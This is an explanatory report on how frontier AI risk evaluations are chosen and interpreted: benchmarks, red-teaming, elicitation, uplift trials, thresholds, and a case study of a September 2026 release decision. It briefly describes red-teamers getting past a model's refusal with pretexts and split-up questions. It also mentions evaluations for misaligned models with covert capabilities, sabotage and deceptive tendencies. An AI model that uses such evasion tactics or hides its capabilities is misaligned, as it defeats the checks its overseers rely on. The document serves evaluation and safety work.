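# How Frontier AI Risk Evaluation Methods Are Chosen, and Whether the Choices Are Defensible

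## What risk evaluations are for and the four main methods

Frontier AI risk evaluations test whether the most capable general-purpose AI models could contribute to severe harm. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run many of them in-house. Outside evaluators, including the British government's AI Security Institute and the nonprofits METR and SecureBio, run others. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, lists the usual concerns: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. Evaluators can test for each in several ways, and the choice of method matters because different methods can give different results for the same model.

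### What the results decide

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that companies and governments rely partly on these tests when deciding on model releases. A developer can hold a model back, release it to everyone, or restrict access to parts of it. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 went to the general public with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 went to vetted users with looser safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes the tests behind that decision. Anthropic split the next version the same way in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

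A threat model is a description of who or what could cause harm with a model, and by which steps. In one of Anthropic's threat models, a person with an undergraduate science degree uses a model to make and deploy a known chemical or biological weapon. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. Most developers with a safety policy compare their test results with these thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

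A system card reports a developer's tests on one model. A risk report covers the combined risk from all of the developer's models, taking safeguards into account. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, whereas it publishes a system card with each release. In its section on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though the report lists as a limitation that they might have stronger ones than Anthropic believes. Developers use test results in a risk report to support particular claims, so a test is useful only to the extent that it bears on one of them.

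### The four methods

A harmless example makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose a manufacturer of combine harvesters worries that an AI model will let people with no mechanical training attempt repairs that now require a trained mechanic. The worry is reasonable because harvesters have high-pressure hydraulic lines. The threat model is a beginner who diagnoses the fault, takes the machine apart, replaces the part and reassembles the machine with the AI's help. The manufacturer sets its threshold at a significant rise in the beginner's chance of finishing the repair.

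A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored the same way for every model. The manufacturer might write 300 questions about fault codes, torque settings and photographs of worn belts, ask each model all of them, and record the share of right answers. The test is easy to repeat and lets the manufacturer easily compare this year's model with last year's, but it measures only the answers.

In red-teaming, people or programs try to get a model to behave harmfully, adapting their attempts as they go. Suppose the developer has trained the model to send beginners to a dealer for any job involving the hydraulics. Experienced mechanics try to get the instructions anyway. They pose as colleagues, break the job into innocent-looking questions, and try another approach when the model refuses. They then report the worst behaviour they found, perhaps a complete guide to opening a pressurised line.

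Elicitation is the effort that evaluators put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. In an elicitation study, evaluators vary that effort and report the best performance they reached, with some idea of how much work it took. The same model might get 40% of diagnoses right from a bare question, 60% when it can search the service manual, and 75% after further training on old repair logs. (All the harvester figures are invented.)

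Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. An uplift trial is an experiment that compares people who have the model with people who do not. The manufacturer recruits 100 beginners and assigns half of them at random to work with the model. The other half get manuals and a search engine. If 15 of the 50 with the model get the harvester running, and 10 of the 50 without it, then

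uplift = 15/50 − 10/50 = 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10,

or ten percentage points. (With groups this small, a gap of that size could easily be chance.) The trial measures people's success. A model that gives brilliant advice to people who cannot follow it will show no uplift at all.

The Frontier Model Forum published a classification of biological safety evaluations in December 2024 that sorts them along two dimensions. Its methods are benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies, the last of which developers often use to measure uplift. Its other dimension is the subject of the test:

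- general scientific knowledge;
- scientific reasoning, such as reviewing literature or interpreting a graph;
- hazardous biological knowledge, which the Forum subdivides by the stages of an attack: ideation, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification;
- automated processes, in which the model carries out steps itself instead of advising someone.

Tests of safeguards can fall under several of these subjects. With three methods and four subjects, a statement that a model did well on a biology evaluation could refer to any of twelve kinds of test. The Forum lists 18 public examples from 2023 and 2024, but does not present the list as complete. Benchmarks, the cheapest method, appear in 12 of the examples, red-teaming in six and controlled studies in six. Six examples combine two methods.

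Elicitation is missing from that list of methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* treats it as an objective, called "maximal capability evaluation". Testers look for the upper limit of a harmful capability before the developer adds safeguards, and they may use further training and extra tools to reach it. The Forum wants them to base the effort on a specific threat model, such as a thief with little computing power to retrain the stolen model, rather than on an adversary with unlimited resources. Treating elicitation as an objective makes some sense, since evaluators can also put more or less effort into a benchmark or a red-team exercise. But when the same model can score 40% or 75% depending on that effort, the effort needs studying in its own right.

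### From a score to a risk

Once the manufacturer has all four sets of results, it still has to work out what they mean. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Steph Batalis (2026) suggests asking what the researchers actually measured and what claims that supports, two questions she learned from critiquing published papers in her graduate school's biochemistry journal club.

Batalis gives the example of a laboratory treatment after which cells contain less of some protein. The experiment measured only the amount of protein, so the treatment may have suppressed production, or the cells may be breaking the protein down faster. Batalis argues that AI evaluations are similar experiments because they record behaviour under specific conditions, often on a stand-in for what people care about. She does not mean this as a criticism of evaluations, since even a sound result can fail to support a broader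 claim based on it.

Getting from a score to a risk takes a chain of inferences, and the chain can break at any link.

The first link, from score to ability, depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Batalis asks her readers to name the capital of Laos from memory, then to pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both exercises test geography, but picking from a list is much easier, and a high score on a multiple-choice benchmark is evidence of that easier skill. Scores can also be too low. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points to incidental failures that lower capable models' scores, which then reflect quirks of the test environment as well as ability. For example, a model that understands gearboxes might lose marks because the grading program accepted only metric units.

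The next link is from ability to real use. In Batalis's biology example, a model finds errors that test-makers have added to published laboratory protocols. This is not direct evidence that it can help someone whose own experiment has failed. In the barn example, the model may diagnose every fault from a clean written description, but the beginner may describe the wrong noise. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives general reasons why this link is weak. Real tasks often have fuzzy goals and outcomes that are hard to measure, and complex, interactive settings are hard to approximate in an evaluation.

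The link from real use to risk depends on who is using the model and what they already have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an actor's expertise, money, materials and access to the rungs of a ladder. AI can supply some missing rungs, and the danger depends on how far the actor still has to climb. A dealer's mechanic gains little from the harvester model. A beginner without a hoist also gains little, because they still can't lift the engine. The main concern is someone who has a full workshop but no training.

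An uplift trial skips the early steps in this chain because it observes people doing the task. Evaluators still have to show that the volunteers and their barn resemble the ones in the threat model. With a benchmark, they have to justify every step, and even benchmark-makers are unsure how. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reported that all the leading developers had cited the organisation's evaluations, and described the relation between benchmark performance and real-world risk as an open question.

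### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Evaluators can use a test result to rule a danger out, meaning they conclude that a model has not reached a threshold, or to rule it in, meaning they conclude that it has. A test must meet different requirements to support each conclusion.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out the usual procedure. Evaluators identify the ways in which a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for them, and try to get the model to do the proxies. If it can, the developer takes some action, such as withholding release. If it cannot, the developer infers that the model is safe. For that inference to work, Barnett and Thiergart argue, success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. Write D for "the model can do the dangerous task" and P for "the model can do the proxy". Then

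- ruling out needs D ⇒ P, so that not-P implies not-D;
- ruling in needs P ⇒ D, so that P implies D.

The harvester quiz is a poor proxy for whether a model can help a beginner repair a harvester. A model that fails might still help, because the beginner could send it photographs and never mention a fault code. Passing doesn't show that the model would help either, since it might be useless to someone who cannot loosen a seized bolt. A better proxy for ruling out this ability would be a step that nobody can skip, such as identifying the broken part.

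Even then, on Barnett and Thiergart's account, evaluators must also assume that they have thought of every relevant route to harm and drawn out the model's full ability. Evaluators observe only that they did not get the model to do P, which does not prove that the model is unable to do P. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators with enough expertise may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is a person misusing a model. They doubt this is possible for models that act on their own, which might find routes no human would consider.

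Human expert performance is a common threshold for ruling out risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, if novices using the model perform well below expert level on key technical tasks, developers can take this as evidence that an obstacle remains. The Forum notes that this approach assumes risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level.

Many results neither establish a risk nor rule it out. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) goes further, judging that current tests in general cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Developers therefore have to decide what to do when results are inconclusive, and waiting for proof of danger is one of the options. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that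 the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found no strong evidence in the existing tests that models enable amateurs to build such weapons, but still considered Anthropic largely justified in switching on stronger protections.

Anthropic handled two biological and chemical thresholds this way in September 2026. The first concerns help for people with basic training. Anthropic found it hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed this threshold, so it treated the model as if it had. The second, harder threshold concerns replacing the rare specialists a team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of it but applied expanded safeguards anyway. Such judgments have been getting harder to make. Anthropic wrote of an earlier model, Claude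 Opus 4.6, that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### Capability and propensity

So far this section has dealt with a model's capability, meaning what it can do, rather than its propensity, meaning what it tends to do. The harvester model may be capable of explaining how to bypass the switch that stops the blades when the driver leaves the seat. A benchmark of repair questions would not reveal whether it tends to suggest this, unasked, to a farmer in a hurry.

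Someone who misuses a model supplies the bad intention, so evaluators of misuse risk mainly need to know what the model can do. If a model acts by itself, they also need to know what it tends to do. Anthropic therefore lists two separate kinds of evidence against sabotage: tests showing that a model could not carry out irreversible sabotage, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive or manipulate.

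Capability tests cannot replace propensity tests, or vice versa. *PropensityBench* (2025) plotted models' tendency towards unsafe behaviour against their scores on LMArena, a public ranking of general ability, and found the two largely unrelated. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) looked at milder traits, including risk aversion and giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these traits led to predictable differences in task performance.

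Propensity can also distort a measurement of capability, because a model that refuses to answer gets a low score whatever it knows. Anthropic had this problem with Mythos 5.1 in red-teaming, uplift trials and some automated biology tests, so it took several of the scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version that had not been trained to refuse. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks.

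### What makes a choice of method defensible

A choice of method is defensible if it follows from the claim being tested and the evaluators could have justified it before they knew the results. If the manufacturer claims only that this year's model is no more capable than last year's, a benchmark may be enough. If it claims that beginners cannot finish the repair even with the model, it needs either an uplift trial or a test of an essential step in which evaluators try hard to elicit the model's best performance.

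The condition about timing is needed because it is easy to find good reasons for a choice after seeing the results. Suppose the quiz gives an alarming score, the trial shows a small gap, and the manufacturer then announces that trials are the evidence that counts. The manufacturer may well be right, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have said the same if the results had been reversed.

On a test of automated influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (models score too high for it to distinguish between them) and because the campaign's targets were simulated people. Evaluators can detect saturation only from scores, though earlier models' scores can give warning of it. But the simulated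 targets were part of the test's design, so Anthropic could have decided beforehand that no score against them would be conclusive. That rule would also have applied to a reassuringly low score.

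## How developers and evaluators pick a method

Evaluators usually arrive at their methods by elimination. They start from a threat model and use the developer's threshold to decide what to test for. They list methods that could show whether a model has reached that threshold, drop those they cannot run in time or at all, and then weigh the results they have. Different people may take these steps, sometimes years apart, so they may never explicitly choose between a benchmark and a trial.

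### The assumed attacker

Every threat model about misuse includes an attacker, and the most informative tests concern what that attacker lacks. The harvester manufacturer worried about beginners, so it recruited beginners. If it had worried about a gang of trained mechanics who strip stolen machines for parts, the 100 beginners would have been the wrong people to watch, and the quiz on fault codes would have tested what the gang already knew.

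*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis at Tsinghua University, describes an attacker by six attributes: skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has four or five tiers. Money, for example, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, with tier boundaries based largely on what past attacks and plots cost.

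Zhang's two worked examples call for different tests, which an evaluator would have had no reason to choose if both attackers had been called "moderately capable". The first is a radicalised microbiologist with graduate training who acts alone, shares a university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and will spend one to six months on the plan. This person already has most of the knowledge, so a model's knowledge of virology adds little, while its help with planning and organising might add more. Zhang suggests testing the model on planning tasks that it carries out itself, and recruiting participants with doctorates instead of second-year undergraduates. The second is a group of five online criminals who have good AI skills and up to $1 million, but will spend only about a week on the plan. They know little about their target, so Zhang favours testing whether the model can supply the missing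 knowledge, along with studies that run over several sessions.

The same reasoning applies to the attackers in most developers' threat models. Beginners lack both knowledge and practical skill. While models knew less than experts, a knowledge benchmark could help rule out the danger. Once a model has the knowledge, evaluators have to run studies with beginners to find out whether they can act on it. Trained individuals can already act on good advice, so hard troubleshooting questions and planning tasks are more informative for them.

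An expert team may lack only one rare specialist. Evaluators could in principle run an uplift trial with expert teams too. Luca Righetti of METR, who helped run a large laboratory trial with beginners, expects this to be substantially harder because expert teams are hard to recruit and success in novel research is hard to define. It is easier to ask a few experts to work with the model and rate it, which is a form of red-teaming.

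The attacker's time and money also affect how evaluators should score a test. Evaluators often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.02, pass@5 is about 10% and pass@100 is about 87%. Zhang asks which of these two measures better reflects what an attacker can sustain, and most safety policies don't provide a basis for answering. Someone with a month and a budget might well manage 100 attempts, but would also have to recognise the one that worked.

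Zhang collected every description of a cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacker from the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. The start-up Magic gave the most detailed description, of someone with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate and with three months and $1 million of computing to spend on an attack. Other developers wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described none. As a result, outsiders may not notice when two developers that appear to measure the same risk assume different attackers. Zhang wants developers to fill in an attacker profile before each evaluation and log it in a public registry, much as economists register the plans for their trials.

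The thesis does not test whether two teams given the same profile would design similar evaluations. Its examples suggest that a profile largely determines the participants, budget and time limit, but only loosely limits the choice of method. Expert red-teaming, an uplift trial with expert participants and a long planning benchmark would all suit the lone microbiologist profile.

### The wording of the threshold

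Developers write thresholds in a sentence or two, and a single phrase can determine how a test is designed. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the middle of three tiers for chemical and biological weapons covers models that give beginners meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI measures that help relative to a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT came out.

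An uplift trial that followed this wording closely would have to give its control group the tools of 2021. A web search in 2026 often returns an answer written by AI, so a control group with today's internet already has some of the help that the trial is supposed to measure. The gap between the groups would shrink as AI spread, even if the danger did not. A trial with a 2021 baseline would still count help that has since become common. A trial that uses today's internet as the baseline measures how much this particular model adds to what people already have.

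A model reaches the highest tier either by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the whole engineering cycle for a biological threat through connected equipment, without human intervention. Evaluators need experts to test the first possibility, but they have to test the model working alone to assess the second, which no number of expert interviews would rule out.

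### What the policies fix and what they leave open

None of the current policies specifies which method must decide a case. They cover other matters, such as the order of tests or when a developer has to test again.

Before deploying a model, OpenAI first runs what it calls scalable evaluations, which it can run quickly on one model after another. It decides beforehand what score would suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. A lower score can help rule that out. If the model does reach that score, OpenAI considers slower evidence, including expert red-teaming and resource-intensive third-party tests, because the score alone does not establish that the model has crossed the threshold. It makes the final decision by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI therefore commits to setting marks for its quick tests in advance, but it can choose which tests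 to use and how heavily to weigh all the later evidence.

It also treats the result of a single elicitation effort as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and prompts may appear later. OpenAI thinks monitoring for harmful manipulation after release may work better than any pre-release test.

OpenAI (2026) published that framework in May to show how it complies with Californian and European rules. It described an older policy, its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), as the foundation of its approach. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

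Google DeepMind follows Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), which relies on "early warning evaluations" with alert thresholds. A model should reach an alert threshold before it reaches the dangerous level, because it may become more capable before Google's next full assessment. The framework lets Google base the alert on test results, expert assessments or other sources, so it does not prescribe a particular method.

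If a model sets off an alert but Google judges that it is still far from the dangerous level, Google may update the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the old threshold was too cautious. But Google would be changing it after seeing the model's result, and outsiders could assess the change only if they knew how Google had chosen the original threshold. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

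Google also has a rule about when to test again. For a new version of a model it has already assessed, it first checks factors such as size, origin and general benchmark scores. It repeats the full assessment only if it finds a material gain that could undermine the earlier case for safety. If the benchmarks miss a new ability, Google may never run the slower tests that would have found it.

Anthropic has a similar gate. It draws on automated tests, uplift trials, expert red-teaming and outside assessments, but may omit laborious methods such as uplift trials for a model that does not advance the frontier, because they are unlikely to change Anthropic's view of the risk. It may also spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards for that threshold are already in place. This is sensible, because experts are scarce and tests that cannot change a decision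 are a poor use of their time. But it depends on Anthropic being right about which models advance the frontier, which it has to judge from less laborious tests.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets quality standards for evaluations but lets developers choose the methods. Signatories agree that their evaluations will be at least state of the art, use methods that suit the model and the risk, and include open-ended testing that might reveal something unexpected. The code's examples of methods include question sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies. OpenAI's governance framework publicly summarizes the company's approach under the code, and Anthropic has written a Frontier Compliance Framework for the same purpose. The code therefore affects the choice of method mostly through documents that the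 companies write themselves.

These policies include assumptions about an attacker even for risks that involve no attacker in the ordinary sense. Google tests for misuse conservatively because outsiders might work harder than its own evaluators to draw out a model's abilities. It does not expect outsiders to put more resources into automating AI research than it does, so for that threshold it may also use evidence of its own progress.

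### Time, money and access

Evaluators may know which method would best answer their question but lack the money or staff to use it. In 2025, Righetti helped run a laboratory trial with the research organisation Active Site. The team randomly assigned 153 beginners to a group with AI models or a group with only the internet, then watched them attempt basic laboratory work for eight weeks. They found no significant effect on whether participants finished all the core tasks. Righetti reports that the trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took the full attention of four people for more than a year.

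A benchmark can cost more to make than a trial. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about laboratory problems, cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, a larger set on biology research, cost $2.9 million. The trial's cost falls between the two. A benchmark's main advantage is speed, since evaluators can run it again on every new model. Developers typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and release, according to Righetti, and four new frontier models came out while his trial was running.

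Benchmarks also go out of date. Righetti points out that much of their value for safety came from showing that models did worse than experts, and that models now overtake experts on most new benchmarks within months. If a $0.4 million benchmark stayed useful for half a year, replacing it each time would cost $0.8 million a year, or $5.8 million if each replacement cost as much as LAB-Bench. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so letting participants use one more model adds little to it.

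Righetti therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, with benchmarks for every release in between. The trials would show how far to trust the benchmark scores. He limits the proposal to releases that a developer can partly reverse. If a trial finds a danger after release, a company that runs its model on its own servers can still tighten the safeguards. A company that has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot get them back. A trial is therefore most useful to that company before release, although that is also when there is the least time to run one.

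In Righetti's experience, finding staff is a bigger obstacle than finding money. A trial needs people who can run a laboratory study with 153 beginners, get ethical approval, and read hundreds of pages of conversations to find where a model gave bad advice. He wants AI companies and government institutes to pool their efforts and build permanent teams.

Secrecy rules out some methods. OpenAI notes that much of the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, so nobody can study that danger fully outside a classified setting. It has focused on biology instead, mainly because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

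Outside evaluators have the further problem of depending on the developer for access. For example, only the developer can supply a helpful-only version of a model. Anthropic gives some outside evaluators such versions, but it ran most of its tests of Mythos 5.1 in-house.

These limits explain why a developer has benchmark scores on the day of release but usually no trial, but they do not make the scores better evidence of what a beginner can do in a laboratory.

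### One decision: Mythos 5.1 and biological weapons

Anthropic's September 2026 decision about Claude Mythos 5.1 shows the whole sequence. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is for helping people with basic training make known weapons. Its CB-2 threshold is for replacing the rare specialist whom a well-resourced team would need to make novel weapons.

Anthropic ran automated tests for each threshold and set a mark for what it called "notable capability" on each test:

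| Test | Threshold | Mark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CB-1 | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA orders that evade safety screening | CB-1 | success for all 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | better than 75% of 57 skilled people | passed |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | better than a standard protein model | passed |

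Anthropic also tested the model with people. Experts in biology and chemistry tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with it and rated how much it helped. Separately, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Anthropic also lists uplift trials among its methods, but the human results it published are ratings and scores from people who all had the model, and it reported no comparison group that worked without it.

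Anthropic states in its summary that Mythos 5.1 has the CB-1 capability, but in the detailed section it says only that the model "may cross" the threshold. The weaker claim fits the evidence better. The model passed two of the three automated tests, one of them narrowly, and Anthropic plans to retire the third because it doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work. None of the three tests shows that a person with basic training would succeed.

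Anthropic made this judgement mostly out of caution carried over from earlier models. It had already treated several of them as having CB-1 capabilities, and Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable, so it treated Mythos 5.1 the same way. People would have learned a good deal from a trial with beginners, but the trial would have changed Anthropic's decision only if the company had been prepared to remove safeguards after a null result.

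For CB-2, the automated tests suggested danger, but Anthropic based its decision on what experts had seen in the human tests. It did so because it regards the two automated sequence tests as "necessary but insufficient" signs of an ability to design new biological agents.

The experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (insights that few people in the world could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, presented overoptimistic plans until someone challenged them, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic concluded that such a model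 could not replace a leading specialist.

The crop-disease exercise fits that conclusion less well. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the general microbiologists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with its partner in the exercise, Frontier Design Group, that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. That comes close to what CB-2 describes. However, only five teams took part, and the specialists had relevant doctorates but were not necessarily world leaders.

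The red-teaming also has a weakness, because the experts generally used the earlier helpful-only version of the model. Anthropic suspects that this version showed the disqualifying faults somewhat more strongly than the final one. It found similar faults in the final model, but still lowered its confidence modestly. Anthropic therefore ruled out CB-2 partly on evidence from a version that may have been worse at scientific work than the one it released.

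The result also depended on a recent change to the threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026 changed the CB-2 threshold from a model that could "significantly help" with novel weapons to one that could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. The policy Zhang surveyed in April gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of the people such a model might help. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticised the new wording as narrower.

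The two phrases require different evidence. Evaluators would test whether a model significantly helps a team by comparing teams with and without it, and whether it can substitute for a specialist by comparing it, or a team using it, with the specialist. Some of the September results therefore count differently under each wording. The biologists' median rating of 2 describes real help to experts, and seven of the nine people who assessed the crop-disease task thought it would have been impossible without the model. Both results would have been evidence, though perhaps not conclusive, that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold under the old wording. Under the new wording, a model can save an expert a great deal of time and still fall well short of the threshold.

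One argument for the change is that "significantly" has no obvious cut-off, whereas evaluators can at least look for a leading specialist to compare the model with. If a shortage of such specialists is the main barrier to novel weapons, as Anthropic believes, then evaluators are right to test whether a model can replace them. But a model that greatly speeds up existing experts could also be dangerous, and the new threshold does not cover it unless it also replaces the missing specialists.

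Anthropic published the new wording 18 days before the results for Mythos 5.1. Outsiders cannot tell from those dates how much it already knew about the model when it chose the wording. The verdict affected the release less than it might have, because Anthropic applied its expanded safeguards anyway.

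## Benchmarks and red-teaming: what scores and clean results show

High benchmark scores, such as the two that Anthropic discounted for CB-2, are easier to explain away than low ones. In red-teaming, clean results are easier to explain away, because failing to get a harmful answer may prove very little, whereas getting one proves that the model can give it.

### How test-makers build a benchmark

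A benchmark gives a numerical score for an ability that cannot be observed directly. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. The paper describes a benchmark as a task and a scoring rule that together stand in for an ability. In GSM8K, for example, the task is to solve school word problems with short answers, the scoring rule counts an answer as right only if it matches the key exactly, and the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning.

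A benchmark's questions are a sample of everything its makers could have asked, and a sample chosen for convenience can mislead. For example, if they copy questions from an exam that bans calculators, they also copy numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score won't predict how well a model calculates with harder numbers. About one benchmark in eight took all its questions from readily available data.

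Biology benchmarks differ in where their questions come from. ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, uses published protocols with added errors, like the test in Batalis's example. Epoch AI objects that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons, came out of research on making models forget hazardous facts, and many of its questions resemble a science quiz. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical laboratory problems written so that their answers should not turn up in a web search. Epoch AI considers it by far the most informative of the three about real danger.

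Test-makers also choose an answer format and a way to grade answers. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 40% used multiple choice for at least part of the test, and 81% marked at least some answers by exact match. Both choices make grading easy. Free answers are closer to what a user would see, but they are harder to grade, and 17% of the benchmarks used another language model to judge at least some of them. About a fifth required answers in a set layout such as JSON, a format for computer-readable data, so a misplaced bracket can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

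Finally, a score needs something to compare it with. The experts' average of 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test came from virologists who had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities. Without that figure, anyone would take a model that scored 30% for a poor virologist. Yet only 32% of the benchmarks in the review came with a human baseline, and only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. (Reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate, and most of the benchmarks had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.)

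The conclusion can also depend on the choice of baseline. The harvester manufacturer could compare a model with its average mechanic, its best mechanic or a farmer with the manual, and the same score might be higher than two of these baselines and lower than the third.

### What a low score can rule out

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for tests of traits, such as personality, that nobody can measure directly. It includes content validity (the items cover everything important about the ability), ecological validity (the tasks resemble the real setting), and predictive validity (the scores forecast later performance). A quiz on torque settings might cover the manual thoroughly and still not predict how well someone makes repairs in a muddy field. Just over half of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than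 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

A test with limited validity can still help to rule a danger out. Suppose that a beginner who tries to grow a virus will run into problems they cannot solve alone. The argument then goes:

1. The beginner needs the model to solve those problems.
2. A model that could solve them would do well on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.
3. This model does far worse on the test than people who can solve them.
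4. So this model cannot give the beginner what they need.

The second premise is Barnett and Thiergart's condition for ruling out, and it is a fairly weak requirement on the test. The test can be easier than the real task and can leave out all the laboratory bench work, as long as a capable model would not fail it. The argument also needs a wide gap in the third premise, because a model somewhat worse than an expert could still greatly help a beginner.

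Inferring danger from a high score requires many more assumptions than inferring safety from a low one. Even if the model outperforms experts, a beginner using it still has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it properly, carry out the advice by hand and have access to a laboratory. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons put most weight on two of these obstacles, hands-on skill and access to equipment, though it thought they might overrate the first. Question-and-answer tests barely measure either, so Epoch AI called a high score "highly ambiguous" and a low one a good sign.

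### What saturation does to the argument

In early 2023, models did worse than human experts on most of the public biology benchmarks that Epoch AI tracked. By June 2025, they had clearly passed the experts on most of them and were approaching full marks. Developers still relied heavily on such tests, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

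Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how far this had gone across 60 widely used text benchmarks, most of them tests of general ability. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to its apparent ceiling and the differences between them are too small to distinguish from noise. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

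R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation = exp(−R²),

where SE is the standard error of the difference. The index runs from 0 to 1, and 0.7 or more counts as high. Suppose that a benchmark has 400 questions and that the two scores are 92% and 88%. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if the test had only √400 = 20 questions, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. That gives SE ≈ 0.095, R ≈ 0.42 and a saturation of about 0.84.

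By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. That count depends a good deal on the formula's use of the square root of the number of questions. Using the full 400 instead lowers the example above from 0.84 to 0.03, which counts as low saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change to their data, the ranking of the benchmarks barely moved, but only 18% stayed in the same category.

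Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, too few to draw a firm conclusion. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age.

In a risk evaluation, how models compare with people matters more than how they compare with one another. If five models score between 40% and 60% on a test where experts average 22%, the test still distinguishes the models well, but their scores are no longer reassuring. If all five score about 2%, the test cannot distinguish them, a pattern Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Stagnation is a defect for most purposes, but in a risk evaluation such low scores may be good evidence that none of the models is dangerous.

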